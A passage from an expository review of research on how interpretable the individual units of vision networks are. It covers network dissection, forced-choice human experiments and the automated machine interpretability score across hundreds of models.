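Bau and colleagues propose that these patterns arise because units come to represent the concepts a network needs for its task. Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021) tested a similar idea in *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, using artificial images whose concepts were all known in advance. Each image contained two figures, each a square, circle or triangle in red, blue or green, which gives 15 concepts: three shapes, three colours and nine combinations. When the training labels specified the shapes and colours of both figures, a small CNN recovered the concepts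 very well. When the label specified only whether a square was present, the second layer recovered 10 of the 15. With extra training terms that push groups of filters to respond to the same regions, it recovered 14.

The SemanticLens study found a similar pattern with photographs. It scores a unit's "clarity" by using DINOv2 to measure how similar the unit's most activating images are to each other. A ResNet-50 trained to sort images into 26 classes had an average clarity of 44%, compared with 30% for one trained only to separate animals from objects. More demanding labels seem to give clearer units, at least for tasks this simple.

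### Dropout, batch normalization and random seeds

Bau and colleagues also varied how they trained a single network, an AlexNet on Places205, while keeping the architecture and the training images fixed.

| Change in training | Accuracy | Detectors in conv5 |
|---|---|---|
| New random starting weights (three runs) | 50.0% | Similar numbers in every run |
| No dropout | 49.2% | More for textures, fewer for objects |
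| Batch normalization in every convolutional layer | 50.5% | Far fewer |

Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too much on any one of them. In the standard AlexNet, it applies only to the fully connected layers, so removing it there changed what units in an earlier layer learned to detect.

Batch normalization speeds up training by rescaling each unit's activations across a batch of training images to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The network that used it was the most accurate of the variants but had far fewer detectors. Only one network used it, but the three runs with different starting weights had such similar counts that chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

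Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalization makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training, which would spread concepts over many units, as their random rotations did. They didn't test this. Batch normalization treats each unit separately, so any rotation would have to come from the training that follows. ResNet and DenseNet have batch normalization built in and still rank highest. Either some other feature of these networks more than makes up for the loss of concept detectors, or the loss is smaller in them than in AlexNet.

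Varshneya and colleagues treat the loss from batch normalization as established and designed their training terms to partly undo the normalization when they work out where a filter is active. The SemanticLens researchers found a similar effect in VGG-13 networks trained on a small part of ImageNet. Batch normalization lowered average clarity from 41.8% to 35.5% without dropout, and from 47.1% to 39.6% with it. Dropout raised clarity in VGG-13 both with and without batch normalization, but changed it by only about a point in a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-50. Batch normalization had no consistent effect on their measure of polysemanticity, which checks whether a unit's top images fall into unrelated groups.

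### When detectors appear

Bau and colleagues applied network dissection to copies of the Places205 AlexNet saved at different stages of training. Object and part detectors began to appear at around 10,000 iterations, very early in the standard run of 300,000. At 256 images per iteration, that is about 2.6 million images, or slightly more than one pass through the dataset.

Zhou and colleagues found no sign that conv5 units generally begin as texture or material detectors and later become object detectors. Individual units do change, though. One unit they followed already responded to snowy mountains at iteration 2,446. Two others detected roads first, and then one became a car detector and the other an airplane detector. Roads and cars often appear in the same photographs, and runways look a lot like roads, so these units may have detected the background first and the object later.

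### Detectors and accuracy on new tasks

Networks with more object detectors also tend to do better on new tasks. Bau and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise human actions, such as gardening or fishing, from the activations of each network's last convolutional layer. The classifier's accuracy correlated positively with the network's number of unique object detectors. Zhou and colleagues found the same correlation on two scene datasets and one object dataset. Both studies used the same type of classifier throughout and changed only the network supplying the activations.

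But the supervised and self-supervised networks form two separate clusters in these plots. Supervised networks have more object detectors and also transfer better, which would produce a positive correlation even if the number of detectors made no difference within either group. Wider layers also give the classifier more inputs and make it easier to match many concepts.

The ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet was the best network for recognising actions, although the one trained on Places365 had more unique object detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that it also matters whether a network's concepts suit the new task. Zhou and colleagues' results fit this idea, since networks did better on scenes when trained on Places and on objects when trained on ImageNet.

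The rotation experiment is a stronger reason not to treat the correlation as causal. Rotating AlexNet's conv5 removed most of its unique detectors, but a linear classifier of the type used here should perform equally well on the rotated layer, because rotation preserves all distances and angles between the images' activations. The detectors therefore can't be what makes the classifier accurate. Training that gives a network useful features probably also tends to align some of them with single units.

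### Vision transformers and foundation models

Very few studies rank vision transformers or foundation models by the concepts their units match. Colin and colleagues note that "surprisingly little work" compares vision models on interpretability at all, and attribute this to the lack of a common, reliable scale. Most later work on dissection has had other aims. La Rosa and Gilpin applied their open vocabulary to the units of convolutional layers. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* applies network dissection to a ConvNeXt and a ResNet-50 and finds mainly object and scene detectors in both, but it does so to study rotation.

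Part of the difficulty is technical, since network dissection takes a convolutional layer's activation maps as input. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gets around this for a ViT-B/16 by arranging the patches' values as a map. It then compares labelling methods on three networks, and CLIP-Dissect gave more diverse labels than network dissection on all but ConvNeXt. Oikarinen and Weng applied CLIP-Dissect to a ViT-B/16 but showed only example units. Many of the clearest ones responded to places such as kitchens and highways, even though the network was trained on ImageNet's object labels.

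*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a ranking. It uses CLIP-Dissect to label units in four vision transformers that were trained differently. One was trained on labelled images, and the others are DINOv2, CLIP and MAE, a self-supervised model that learns to fill in hidden parts of images. All four have 12 blocks with 768 labelled units each, so this comparison holds both depth and width fixed, unlike the older comparison of architectures, but the training data still differ a lot.

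The supervised transformer tended to have the largest number of distinct concepts and MAE the smallest. In all four models, early layers had fewer than 100 concepts and late layers roughly twice as many. The early layers had as many labelled units as the late layers, but many shared a label. In the supervised model's first layer, for example, 19 units were labelled "green". Fine-tuning three of the models on bird species or blood cells generally reduced the number of concepts in the late layers.

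This looks like the old result for supervised and self-supervised AlexNets, but it depends on the choice of threshold. Dorszewski and colleagues counted a unit only if its label fitted better than the average label in the same layer. That leaves about 310 to 330 units per layer in every model, regardless of how well its labels fit overall. DINOv2's labels fitted better on average, with a mean score of 0.21 compared with about 0.17 for the other three transformers. The researchers acknowledge that DINOv2 would have more concepts than the others if one fixed threshold were used for all models. A self-supervised model could then have the most, which would be unexpected given the 2017 results.

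There is even less evidence on size, and it concerns attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention step that each mix information between patches in their own way. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (Madasu, Lal and colleagues, 2024) matched the heads in the last four layers of six CLIP models with short text descriptions. ChatGPT then named the property that each head's descriptions had in common, such as colour or location. Heads in the two large models shared a property with other heads less often, with scores of 0.34 and 0.36 compared with 0.44 to 0.54 for the four smaller models.

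The other measure is the share of heads for which at least three descriptions fit the named property. Among models trained on the LAION-2B collection, it rose from 0.17 in the smaller model to 0.56 in the large one. But among OpenAI's models, the large one scored 0.453 and one of the smaller ones 0.437. The large model has 64 heads in those layers and the smaller one has 48, so 29 and 21 heads passed. If one more head in the large model had failed, the two would have tied.

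## Forced-choice experiments with people

Forced-choice experiments test whether people understand a unit by checking if they can predict which of two new images activates it more. This tests understanding more directly than counting concept detectors, which researchers can do without anyone trying to understand a unit.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) introduced the task in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* to compare two ways of explaining units in a single network, GoogLeNet. Researchers later used the task to rank networks, which is more demanding. If people can get some answers right without understanding the unit, this may raise the scores of both explanations about equally, but it could easily raise one network's score more than another's.

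### What happens in a trial

To prepare a trial, the researchers run a large set of photographs through the network, average the unit's activation map for each one into a single number, and rank the photographs by that number. Unlike network dissection, the task does not account for where in the image the unit is active.

The participant sees nine reference images from the bottom of the ranking on the left of the screen and nine from the top on the right. Two new photographs, the query images, appear in the centre, one from each end of the ranking. The participant picks the query image that better fits the images on the right by clicking a number from 1 to 3, which also records their confidence. The screen then shows which image was correct.

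Suppose the unit responds to dog faces. The nine images on the right might show dogs of various breeds, and the two in the centre a terrier on a sofa and a plate of pasta. Most people would pick the terrier without needing to know anything about neural networks. Borowski and colleagues told participants without a technical background that the images on the right were a computer program's favourites. The model's human interpretability score is the share of correct answers, averaged over units. Random guessing gives a score of 50%.

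The images on the left can have a theme of their own, because Borowski and colleagues measured activations before the ReLU step removes negative values. Certain kinds of images could therefore produce strongly negative activations in a unit, rather than activations near zero. For some of the easiest units, the two sets seemed to contrast dogs with humans, or food with cats.

More reference images made the task easier. People got 73% right with a single strongly activating photograph and nothing on the left, and 91% with nine images on each side. Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could because they wanted an upper limit on how much the images help. They also say they were often surprised when participants found the right answer, and didn't know how the participants had done it.

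### Photographs against synthetic images

The reference images can also be synthetic. In feature visualization, a program starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. These images are appealing because they should contain only what activates the unit, while photographs include other things too. If a unit responds to feathers, its top photographs will show birds, and a person can't easily tell whether the unit responds to the feathers, the beaks or the sky behind them.

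Borowski and colleagues had intended the photographs only as a baseline, but photographs helped people more than synthetic images did. In the first experiment, people got 92% right with photographs and 82% with synthetic images, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any reference images, they were close to chance.

The same pattern appeared in a second lab experiment, in which people familiar with neural networks did no better than people who weren't. It appeared again when Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) repeated part of the first experiment online for *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* All three experiments used GoogLeNet and nine reference images of each kind.

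| Experiment | Participants | Units | Correct with photographs | Correct with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lab experiment | 10 | 45 | 92% | 82% |
| Second lab experiment | 23 | 80 | 91% | 72% |
| Online | 260 | 9 | 84% | 65% |

Scores were 10 to 19 points higher with photographs than with synthetic images in every comparison, so that result looks reliable. The scores themselves are much less stable. GoogLeNet's score with photographs was 8 points lower online than in the first lab experiment, and its score with synthetic images was 17 points lower. The units and participants differed, so it's hard to say what caused the drop, but scores from different experiments can't be compared.

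One might object that the photographs had an unfair advantage, since the two query images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That's a fair answer, but synthetic images might still be better at showing exactly what in a picture activates a unit.

The 2021 study tested this with a different task. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different area. They placed one patch where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. People had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. For example, someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' eyes rather than whole dogs should do well at this.

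People got 60% right without any reference images and between 66% and 68% with them, whether the references were photographs, synthetic images or a mixture. The synthetic images therefore had no clear advantage over photographs, even at the task that should suit them best. The two lead researchers, who had designed the experiment, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants.

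The group without references knew nothing about the unit but still scored 60%, above chance, probably because they assumed that a unit responds to whatever is prominent in the picture. Zimmermann and colleagues found that always choosing the copy with the main object left uncovered gives about 63%, and so does always choosing the copy whose patch hides the plainer area. Including this group let them see how much of people's scores came from such shortcuts.

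### Nine models

In their 2023 comparison of networks, Zimmermann and colleagues returned to the original task with nine reference images on each side. They had two reasons to think that larger models trained on more data might be easier to understand. Models trained on larger datasets make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people also use. And a model with more units has less need to store features in superposition, so each unit might have a clearer meaning.

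They chose nine models to test several differences in design and training.

| What differs | Models |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | From GoogLeNet (6.8 million) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
| Depth and width | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
| Type of building block | ViT-B, ConvNeXt-B |
| Training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B, each with and without CLIP training |
| Adversarial robustness | ResNet-50, Robust ResNet-50 |

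WideResNet-50 is a ResNet-50 with more channels per layer. Robust ResNet-50 was trained to withstand adversarial changes, tiny alterations to an image that make an ordinary network misclassify it. The CLIP models learned from 400 million captioned images, and the others from about 1 million ImageNet photographs.

The contrasts in the table mix the effects of dataset size and model size with other differences. The CLIP models were trained with captions instead of class labels, as well as on 400 times as many images as their counterparts. The smallest and largest models also have quite different architectures. A better test of model size would train one architecture at several sizes on the same data. The range of sizes is also modest, since ConvNeXt-B has only about 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues say they couldn't test the largest vision model of the time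 because its weights weren't public. They think larger models are unlikely to change the results, which is a guess based on the trend in these nine.

### Units, participants and checks

The researchers tested 84 units per model and 767 in all. The total is slightly more than nine times 84, presumably because the later, harder tests included some units that weren't in the main one. For most models they sampled from convolutional layers, normalization layers and the outputs of the blocks that shortcuts skip over. They left out the first convolutional layer, whose filters people can inspect directly.

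For GoogLeNet, however, the researchers followed the earlier experiments and sampled only from the last layer of each block. This might affect the ranking, because if units at the end of a block are easier to understand than those in the middle, GoogLeNet would have an advantage unrelated to its age or size. The researchers didn't separately compare the other models' block outputs with GoogLeNet's.

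Each unit had ten different sets of images, and three people saw each set, giving 30 answers per unit. Each person answered 40 real trials, each about a different unit, so each model needed 63 people for each kind of reference image. Participants each earned $2.79 for doing the task on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

Online workers sometimes click at random, so the researchers screened both participants and responses. They admitted only people with at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%, who then had to pass practice trials. They dropped anyone who missed more than one of five obvious trials, finished in under 135 seconds, took longer than 2,500 seconds, or chose the same position on the screen more than 90% of the time. Of 133,310 responses, 76,000 passed every check. Another 10,570 failed only because the person had already taken part.

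Dropping so many responses probably raises the scores, since people who find the task confusing are more likely to fail the practice trials. But the same rules applied to every model, so they shouldn't favour one over another.

The researchers decided that a difference of 10 percentage points between two models would matter in practice, and calculated in advance that they needed about 86 units per model to detect it reliably. They settled on 84 to make the number of participants come out even. The experiment was therefore not designed to detect differences of 2 or 3 points. Scores in their pilot had a standard deviation of about 15 points. If units within each model vary by about that much, the difference between two models has a margin of error of roughly 4.5 points.

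### No model beat GoogLeNet

With photographs as references, all nine models scored about 80%. Most differences between them weren't statistically significant. No model did better than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest of the nine, and the ViT and ConvNeXt models did somewhat worse.

Zimmermann and colleagues describe this result in three ways. In the body of the paper, they report no practically relevant differences between any of the models. In the abstract, they also see hints of a regression, with newer models giving up interpretability for accuracy. On their project page, they call GoogLeNet "still more interpretable than eight state-of-the-art vision models". The first description fits the data best. GoogLeNet scored highest, but its lead over most of the others was a few points, which is about what chance could produce with 84 units per model.

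The experiment does rule out a large improvement in interpretability, at least for these models. Their accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to about 85% and showed no relation to their interpretability scores with photographs. The scores were also unrelated to how closely a model's decisions resemble people's, which counts against one of the two reasons for expecting larger models to be more interpretable.

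An average over all layers can hide differences within a model. In most of the models, a layer's depth was only weakly related to how easy its units were to understand, but in the two CLIP models, later layers were clearly easier to understand than early ones. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make late layers clearer while making early ones less clear. A ranking based only on late layers, as in network dissection, might therefore place the CLIP models higher.

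### Feature visualizations and the robust ResNet

The researchers also repeated the test with synthetic reference images. Making these fairly for several networks was difficult because earlier researchers had tuned the method almost entirely on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the best settings differed between networks and sometimes between units in the same layer. They wrote a procedure that searches for suitable settings for each unit and ensures that the synthetic images activate that unit at least as strongly as any photograph.

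Zimmermann and colleagues left out the two vision transformers. Ghiasi and colleagues had published a way to make such images for transformers, but one of its steps adds large amounts of noise. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that this step amounts to a random search for activating images, and that the images become unintelligible without it.

In all seven remaining models, synthetic images helped people less than photographs did. Robust ResNet-50 scored significantly higher with synthetic images than every other model except GoogLeNet. A plausible explanation is that robust networks react to fewer noise-like patterns. A program makes each synthetic image by changing pixels to raise a unit's activation, and in an ordinary network it easily ends up with noise-like patterns that people can't interpret. With a robust network, it is more likely to produce something recognisable.

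This advantage partly reflects how well the explanation method works on the network. With photographs, Robust ResNet-50 doesn't stand out in the same way. Scores with synthetic images also tended to fall as the models' accuracy rose, a trend absent with photographs. So the ranking depends on which images people see, even when the task and the networks stay the same.

With photographs, people's confident answers were correct more often than their other answers for almost every model, but with synthetic images this was true for two models at most. People often couldn't tell whether they had learned anything from a synthetic image.

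### Less extreme images

The 80% score comes from an unusually easy version of the task. The strongly activating query image ranked just below the 180 reference photographs, out of about 1.2 million in ImageNet's training set. Hardly any image a network normally processes produces such strong activation.

Zimmermann and colleagues therefore ran harder versions with ResNet-50 and its CLIP counterpart. They kept the same reference images but took the query images from less extreme parts of the ranking, first at the 99th percentile, then at the 95th and 85th. Accuracy with photographs dropped sharply at the first step and then kept falling. With synthetic images, it was close to chance at the 99th percentile. The researchers didn't use synthetic images in the later versions because scores with them had been fairly low even in the easy one.

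The first step, which the researchers call a slight change, may be slight in activation, but it moves the query image from about 200th to about 12,000th in rank. That image still activates the unit more than 99% of all photographs do, so a person who understood what the unit detects ought to recognise it more often than these participants did.

The harder task could be unfair. If a unit responds to one thing at its highest activations and to something else slightly lower down, the reference images would show the first thing and the query image the second. To check for this, Zimmermann and colleagues looked at how the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units were distributed. Each distribution had a single smooth peak, with no separate bump at the high end, so they concluded that the easy and hard query images probably reflect the same behaviour.

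This check isn't very convincing. The units came from GoogLeNet, which wasn't in the harder tests, and a smooth distribution doesn't show that the images along it share the same content. The work on Clustered Compositional Explanations suggests that most units respond to different things at different activation strengths.

Whichever explanation is right, the top images give people a poor idea of how the unit responds to other images. The labels from network dissection have much the same limitation.

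Scores on the easy test don't predict scores on the harder ones very well. Almost every unit became harder to understand, but the size of the drop had little to do with the unit's score on the easy test. A ranking of models at the 99th percentile could therefore differ from the published one. Whether it would is unknown, because the harder tests covered only two of the nine models.

### The public dataset

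Zimmermann and colleagues published their data as *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (IMI, 2023). Each entry records a person's choice, their confidence and how long they took. The dataset also includes the query and reference images for every unit, so other researchers can reconstruct what people saw. Responses that failed a quality check are in a separate file. The first release had more than 120,000 responses, of which more than 69,000 passed the checks. The final paper reports somewhat more responses.

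The project's main purpose was to help researchers replace human participants. It cost about $12,000 in payments and fees and covered only 84 units per model. Testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet, a small network, would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around $25,000.

IMI is probably more useful for studying units than for ranking models, because the nine model averages are close together while units within the same model differ a lot. Zimmermann and colleagues made a first attempt to predict a unit's score from its activation patterns, but it failed. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) also uses people's answers in the forced-choice task, to check an automated index. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) later developed an automated score in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*.

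### Right answers without understanding

Colin and colleagues showed that someone who doesn't understand a unit can do more than guess. All of these scores are meant to be compared with a baseline of 50%, which assumes that such a person can only guess.

In one example, the weakly activating images make it obvious that the unit is not a corn detector. If one of the two query images fits with those images, a person can rule it out and correctly pick the other without knowing what the unit does respond to. Some participants had described this strategy to Borowski and colleagues in interviews after the first experiments. Comparison with the group that had no reference images couldn't show how much the strategy helped, because that group didn't see the weakly activating images either.

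Colin and colleagues measured it with a control experiment on two of the nine models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. They kept the weakly activating images but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the ranking, around 25,000th out of 50,000, which carry little or no information about what the unit detects. If people were relying only on the strongly activating images, their accuracy should have fallen to 50%.

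Accuracy fell to 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 people, 2,480 trials, 95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%) and to 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (46 people, 1,840 trials, 95% confidence interval 51.3% to 55.9%). Both are above chance, and the intervals don't overlap, so the shortcut seems to help more with ResNet-50 than with ViT-B/32.

Ruling things out is arguably a legitimate kind of understanding, since knowing what lowers a unit's activation is knowledge about the unit. Borowski and colleagues included the weakly activating images because they help. But for units measured before a ReLU, some of that knowledge is about differences between negative values, which the ReLU sets to zero before the next layer. Knowing what lowers a unit's activation also isn't what people usually mean when they say they know what the unit detects.

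A more serious problem is that the control may not measure how often people use the shortcut in the normal task. People who see nine clear pictures of dogs on the right don't need to study the left side, but they have to rely mostly on it when the nine pictures are unrelated. The control therefore shows how well people can do by elimination when they have to, which may be more than elimination contributes to the original scores.

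### How to correct for the baseline

The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's baseline, which leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and 27 for ViT-B/32 (26.4 if calculated from the rounded figures). This reverses the order, which they take as evidence that raw scores can't be compared across architectures.

Subtraction is a common way to measure what an explanation adds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as the probability of a correct prediction with it minus the baseline probability without it. This works well when the baselines are equal, but a model with a higher baseline has less room to improve. If people understood every unit perfectly, ResNet-50 would gain only 40 percentage points, while ViT-B/32 would gain 46.4.

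The standard correction for guessing in multiple-choice tests takes this into account. Suppose that people understand the unit in a share k of the trials and always answer those correctly. In the remaining trials they do only as well as the people in the control experiment, who are right with probability b. The overall share of correct answers is then

p = k + (1 − k)b

and solving for k gives

k = (p − b) / (1 − b)

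For ResNet-50, this is (0.83 − 0.60) / 0.40, or 57.5%. For ViT-B/32, it is (0.80 − 0.536) / 0.464, or 56.9%. This calculation, which Colin and colleagues don't make, removes the reversal they report.

| Measure | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | 83% | 80% |
| Corrected for guessing, baseline of 50% | 66% | 60% |
| Points above the model's own baseline | 23 | 26.4 |
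| Corrected for guessing, the model's own baseline | 57.5% | 56.9% |

ResNet-50 is ahead on the raw scores, behind after subtraction, and practically level after the correction for guessing. The uncertainty in the baselines alone is larger than the remaining difference. Across the baselines' confidence intervals, the corrected score ranges from about 55% to 59% for both models. The margin of error in the original scores would widen those ranges further.

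The correction for guessing may not be right either. It treats understanding as all or nothing, although a person may have a vague idea of what a unit detects. It also assumes that elimination works equally well for units that people understand and those they don't, but units with a clear theme at the top of the ranking may well have one at the bottom too. The 57% is therefore better read as a sign that the two models can't be separated than as the share of units that people understand.

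The control experiment still casts serious doubt on the nine-model ranking. The two baselines are 6.4 points apart, about twice the gap between the original scores, and nobody has measured the baselines of the other seven models. GoogLeNet's small lead could come from better-understood units, from weakly activating images that are easier to rule out, or from chance. The claim that newer models have become harder to understand depends on similarly small gaps. The finding that they haven't become much easier to understand is better supported, since even the correction most favourable to ViT-B/32 puts it only a few points ahead of ResNet-50.

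## Automated scores that stand in for human judges

The 2023 comparison covered only nine models and 84 units in each because it relied on human participants. A year later, Zimmermann and colleagues used a program instead of people for the forced-choice task and scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. They estimate that the same test with people would have cost over a billion dollars. The program takes less than an hour per model on one graphics card.

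They call the result the machine interpretability score (MIS). It estimates how often people would pick the right image for a unit.

### How the program takes the test

The program gets the same 18 reference images and two query images as a participant. It compares them using DreamSim, a measure of how alike two images look. To compare two images, DreamSim runs each one through several vision networks, which turn it into a list of numbers, and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists. This is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. DreamSim's developers adjusted the networks to match people's judgements of which images look alike.

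Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a query image q and the nine reference images in a set E. For each query, the program computes how much more it resembles the strongly activating references, E⁺, than the weakly activating ones, E⁻:

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

The right answer is the strongly activating query, q⁺, and the wrong one is q⁻. The program gets the task right if Δ(q⁺) is larger than Δ(q⁻). Rather than just counting right answers, Zimmermann and colleagues turn the gap between the two into a probability:

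p = σ(α · [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function σ gives 0.5 for a gap of zero and approaches 1 as the gap grows. The MIS is the average of p over 20 tasks with different images.

The constant α controls how far p moves from 0.5 for a given gap. It's the only number that Zimmermann and colleagues fitted to human answers, using a random 5% of the units that people had judged. They give its value as 0.16. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 4, and if the program multiplied the gap by 0.16, p couldn't exceed σ(0.64), or about 0.65. Yet some units score 0.99, so the program most likely divides by 0.16, as the following example assumes.

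Suppose a unit responds to dog faces, and its weakly activating images happen to show food. The query images are a terrier and a plate of pasta, with these made-up similarities:

| Query image | Similarity to the dog images | Similarity to the food images | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Pasta | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.10 |

The gap is 0.40. Dividing by 0.16 gives 2.5, and σ(2.5) is 0.92. In a harder task, where the dog is small and half hidden, the gap might be 0.08, which gives σ(0.5), or 0.62. If 15 of the unit's tasks were like the first and five like the second, its MIS would be 0.85.

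The program would have picked the right image in all 20 of these tasks, so its accuracy would be 100%. The MIS is lower because it also depends on how clear each choice was.

### Does it predict people's answers?

For single units, the machine interpretability score (MIS) predicts human scores nearly as well as the noise in those scores allows. Across the 767 units in the human dataset, Zimmermann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between the MIS and the human score. Each human score is noisy because it comes from only about 30 answers. They simulated this noise and estimated that even a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only about 0.82.

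Across models, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation was 0.98 and the rank correlation, which compares only the order, was 0.94. These figures are less impressive than they look because the dataset's 14 experimental conditions include harder versions of the test for two of the nine models. Human scores were far lower on those versions, and a few low points can produce a high correlation even if the automated score ranks the nine models poorly on the ordinary test.

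A comparison with two older similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS, also suggests that the test across models is easy to pass.

| Similarity measure | Correlation across units | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| DISTS | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| LPIPS | 0.52 | 0.98 |

LPIPS is much worse than the MIS at predicting which units people understand, but it predicts human scores just as well across models. The correlation across models is therefore weak evidence that the MIS can separate two models whose human scores are a few points apart.

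Zimmermann and colleagues also made predictions about units nobody had tested. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest MIS (average 0.99 in both networks) and the 42 with the lowest (average 0.63 and 0.59). They had 236 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk take the forced-choice test on these units. People did best on the units predicted to be easy and worst on those predicted to be hard, with randomly chosen units in between. Their scores were close to the predicted ones.

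The correlation in the new data was 0.85. Picking units from the two extremes raises a correlation, so this isn't evidence that the MIS does better on new units than on old ones. But the experiment shows that the MIS can find units that people will struggle with, which the earlier attempt to predict scores from activation patterns failed to do.

### The flaws of the forced-choice task

A score that predicts people's answers will also predict the answers they get right for the wrong reasons. Colin and colleagues showed that people can sometimes rule out one query image without knowing what a unit detects. The formula for the MIS includes this shortcut, as rearranging the gap makes clear:

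Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻) = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)]

The first bracket measures how much better the right image fits the strongly activating references. The second measures how much better the wrong image fits the weakly activating ones, which corresponds to choosing by elimination. The two brackets have equal weight.

In the example, the first bracket is 0.30 and the second is 0.10. If the unit's top images had no common theme and resembled the terrier and the pasta equally, the first bracket would drop to zero. The food images would still give a gap of 0.10 and a probability of 0.65, so a unit that nobody could describe would score well above 0.5.

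Zimmermann and colleagues regard elimination as one of two ways to solve the task and don't correct for it. They could do so with little effort by having the program repeat Colin and colleagues' control experiment on all 835 models, giving each model its own baseline. Until someone does this, small differences in MIS between architectures have the same problem as small differences in human scores.

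A unit can also get a good MIS without having learned anything. The average MIS of an untrained ResNet-50 with random weights was already above chance. Its units seemed to depend heavily on colour, which makes their top images look alike. Their scores are arguably fair, since "responds to blue images" is easy to understand.

The program also normally sees only the most extreme images, as people did in the main human test. When Zimmermann and colleagues recomputed the scores with query images from the 2nd and 98th percentiles of each unit's activations, the scores fell a lot. Among the nine models that people had tested, GoogLeNet stayed first, and the two vision transformers and ConvNeXt-B stayed at the bottom. The order in between changed, with ResNet-50 dropping from third to sixth. This is the best available evidence on whether the test's difficulty affects the ranking, and difficulty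 seems to affect the middle more than the ends.

DreamSim, which stands in for the human judge, is itself built from vision networks, including some trained in the style of CLIP, and it might register resemblances that people miss. The close match with human scores makes this less worrying for the kinds of model that people have tested, but doesn't rule it out for the hundreds of others. Zimmermann and colleagues add that if developers train models to raise the MIS, the models could score well and still be hard for people to understand.

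### The ranking of 835 models

Almost all the models come from timm, a widely used collection of vision models. They vary in architecture and training data, but all were trained on ImageNet, at least in the final stage. Zimmermann and colleagues scored every unit except those in the first and last layers and those whose activation never changes.

The models' average scores range from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet ranks first at 0.908, just ahead of one version of ResNet-34 at 0.904. In the human experiment, GoogLeNet might have had an unfair advantage because its units came only from the ends of its blocks. The automated ranking also covers its other layers, so the choice of units can't fully explain its high score.

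Most of the differences between models come from their worst units. The best units are about equally good across models, with the 95th percentile near 0.95 in most of them, but the 5th percentile varies much more. When Zimmermann and colleagues plotted the scores of all units in 15 of the models, most models had a single peak at a fairly high score. The models with the widest spread had a second peak just above 0.5, where the program does little better than chance.

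A small group of low-scoring units can greatly lower a model's average. If a quarter of a model's units scored 0.55 and the rest scored 0.90, the average would be 0.81 instead of 0.90, a drop nearly as large as the gap between the highest- and lowest-ranked models. So a low-ranked model may well have plenty of units that are as clear as GoogLeNet's, and a researcher who only wants to study its clearest units might not notice the difference.

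Colin and colleagues link these bad units to superposition. That is plausible, but the ranking doesn't test it. A unit could also score near 0.5 because it responds to something that DreamSim doesn't detect.

### Accuracy and interpretability

In the human experiment, a model's accuracy on ImageNet had no visible relation to its score. With 835 models, Zimmermann and colleagues found a negative one: more accurate models tend to have a lower MIS. The correlation is about −0.5. (The final paper gives −0.50 in the text and −0.54 in the figure, and for ranks −0.55 and −0.59.)

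A correlation of that size accounts for only a quarter to 30% of the variation between models, so there are many exceptions. Zimmermann and colleagues list the models that no other model beats on both accuracy and MIS. These are some of them:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average MIS |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.0% | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalization | 81.2% | 0.901 |
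| EVA-02 small (a vision transformer) | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer-B36 (convolution and attention) | 88.1% | 0.864 |

EVA-02 is more than 16 percentage points more accurate than GoogLeNet, but its MIS is only 0.018 lower. So although more accurate models are harder to understand on average, they don't have to be, at least up to about 86% accuracy.

The cause of the correlation is also unclear. More accurate models are usually newer and often larger, with different architectures and more training data. The 835 models aren't independent either, since the collection has more than a dozen versions of ResNet-50 alone. Zimmermann and colleagues could rule out one possible cause, input image resolution, because it showed no relation to the MIS.

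### Layer type, depth and width

Zimmermann and colleagues also used the scores to compare types of layer. Linear layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all its inputs, had the highest average scores, followed by convolutional layers, batch normalization layers and layer normalization layers. Layer normalization rescales the activations within a single image and is common in transformers. The differences between layer types are small but statistically significant.

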